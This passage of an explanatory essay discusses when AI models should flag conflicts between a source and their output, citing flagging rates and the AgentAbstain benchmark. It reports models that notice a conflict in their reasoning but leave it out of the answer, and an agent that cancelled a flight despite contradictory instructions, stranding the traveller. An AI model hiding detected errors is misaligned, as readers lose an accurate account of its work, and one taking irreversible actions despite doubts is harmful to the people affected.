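How sure the model needs to be also depends on what is at stake. If *c* is the burden of reading a warning and *L* is the harm from an uncaught error, measured in the same units, a warning is worth giving when the chance of an error is above *c*/*L*. When the warning takes a minute to check and the error would waste an hour, the threshold is one in sixty. For a drug dose it is far lower, so a hospital should accept many false alarms that would not be worthwhile in a refund chatbot.

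A more serious problem is that models miss conflicts, or detect them without reporting them. Suppose the model flags only one conflict in ten, which is about how often GPT-5.1 corrected false claims inside routine requests in the study by Chen and colleagues. It would then warn about 2 of the 20 errors. Of the answers without a warning, 1.8% would be wrong, barely less than the 2% for a model that never gives warnings. Readers would be mistaken to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the source had been checked.

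Flagging is therefore a useful addition to checking the source, but a poor replacement for it. The Qwen results suggest that flagging could improve, because a model that has already written the right value in its reasoning only needs to include it in the answer. A developer could reward this in training, or have a program compare the reasoning with the answer and send conflicts to a reviewer.

Some outputs have no room for a note. A database may have only one field for a date, and a program may accept only numbers. The best solution is to add a field for doubts or a separate log. If neither is possible and the task is to copy, the model should enter the source's value unchanged, so that a later reader can still find the error.

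Copying is the wrong default when the output is an action. If a model orders the mistaken 50 mg dose because the chart lists it, a note flagging the error cannot undo the harm. The model should stop and ask before it acts, but current models are not good at this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were almost identical, but a single change made it wrong to go ahead with one of them. In one such task, a file's details dated a policy to 2024 while the official register listed 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in less than half.

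Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. One cancelled a flight before finding that its rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the traveller without a flight. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent expresses doubts but still takes the action, and this is the right standard. Software around the model can enforce this standard by requiring a comparison of the relevant records before any irreversible step, and by holding that step until a person has resolved any disagreement between them.
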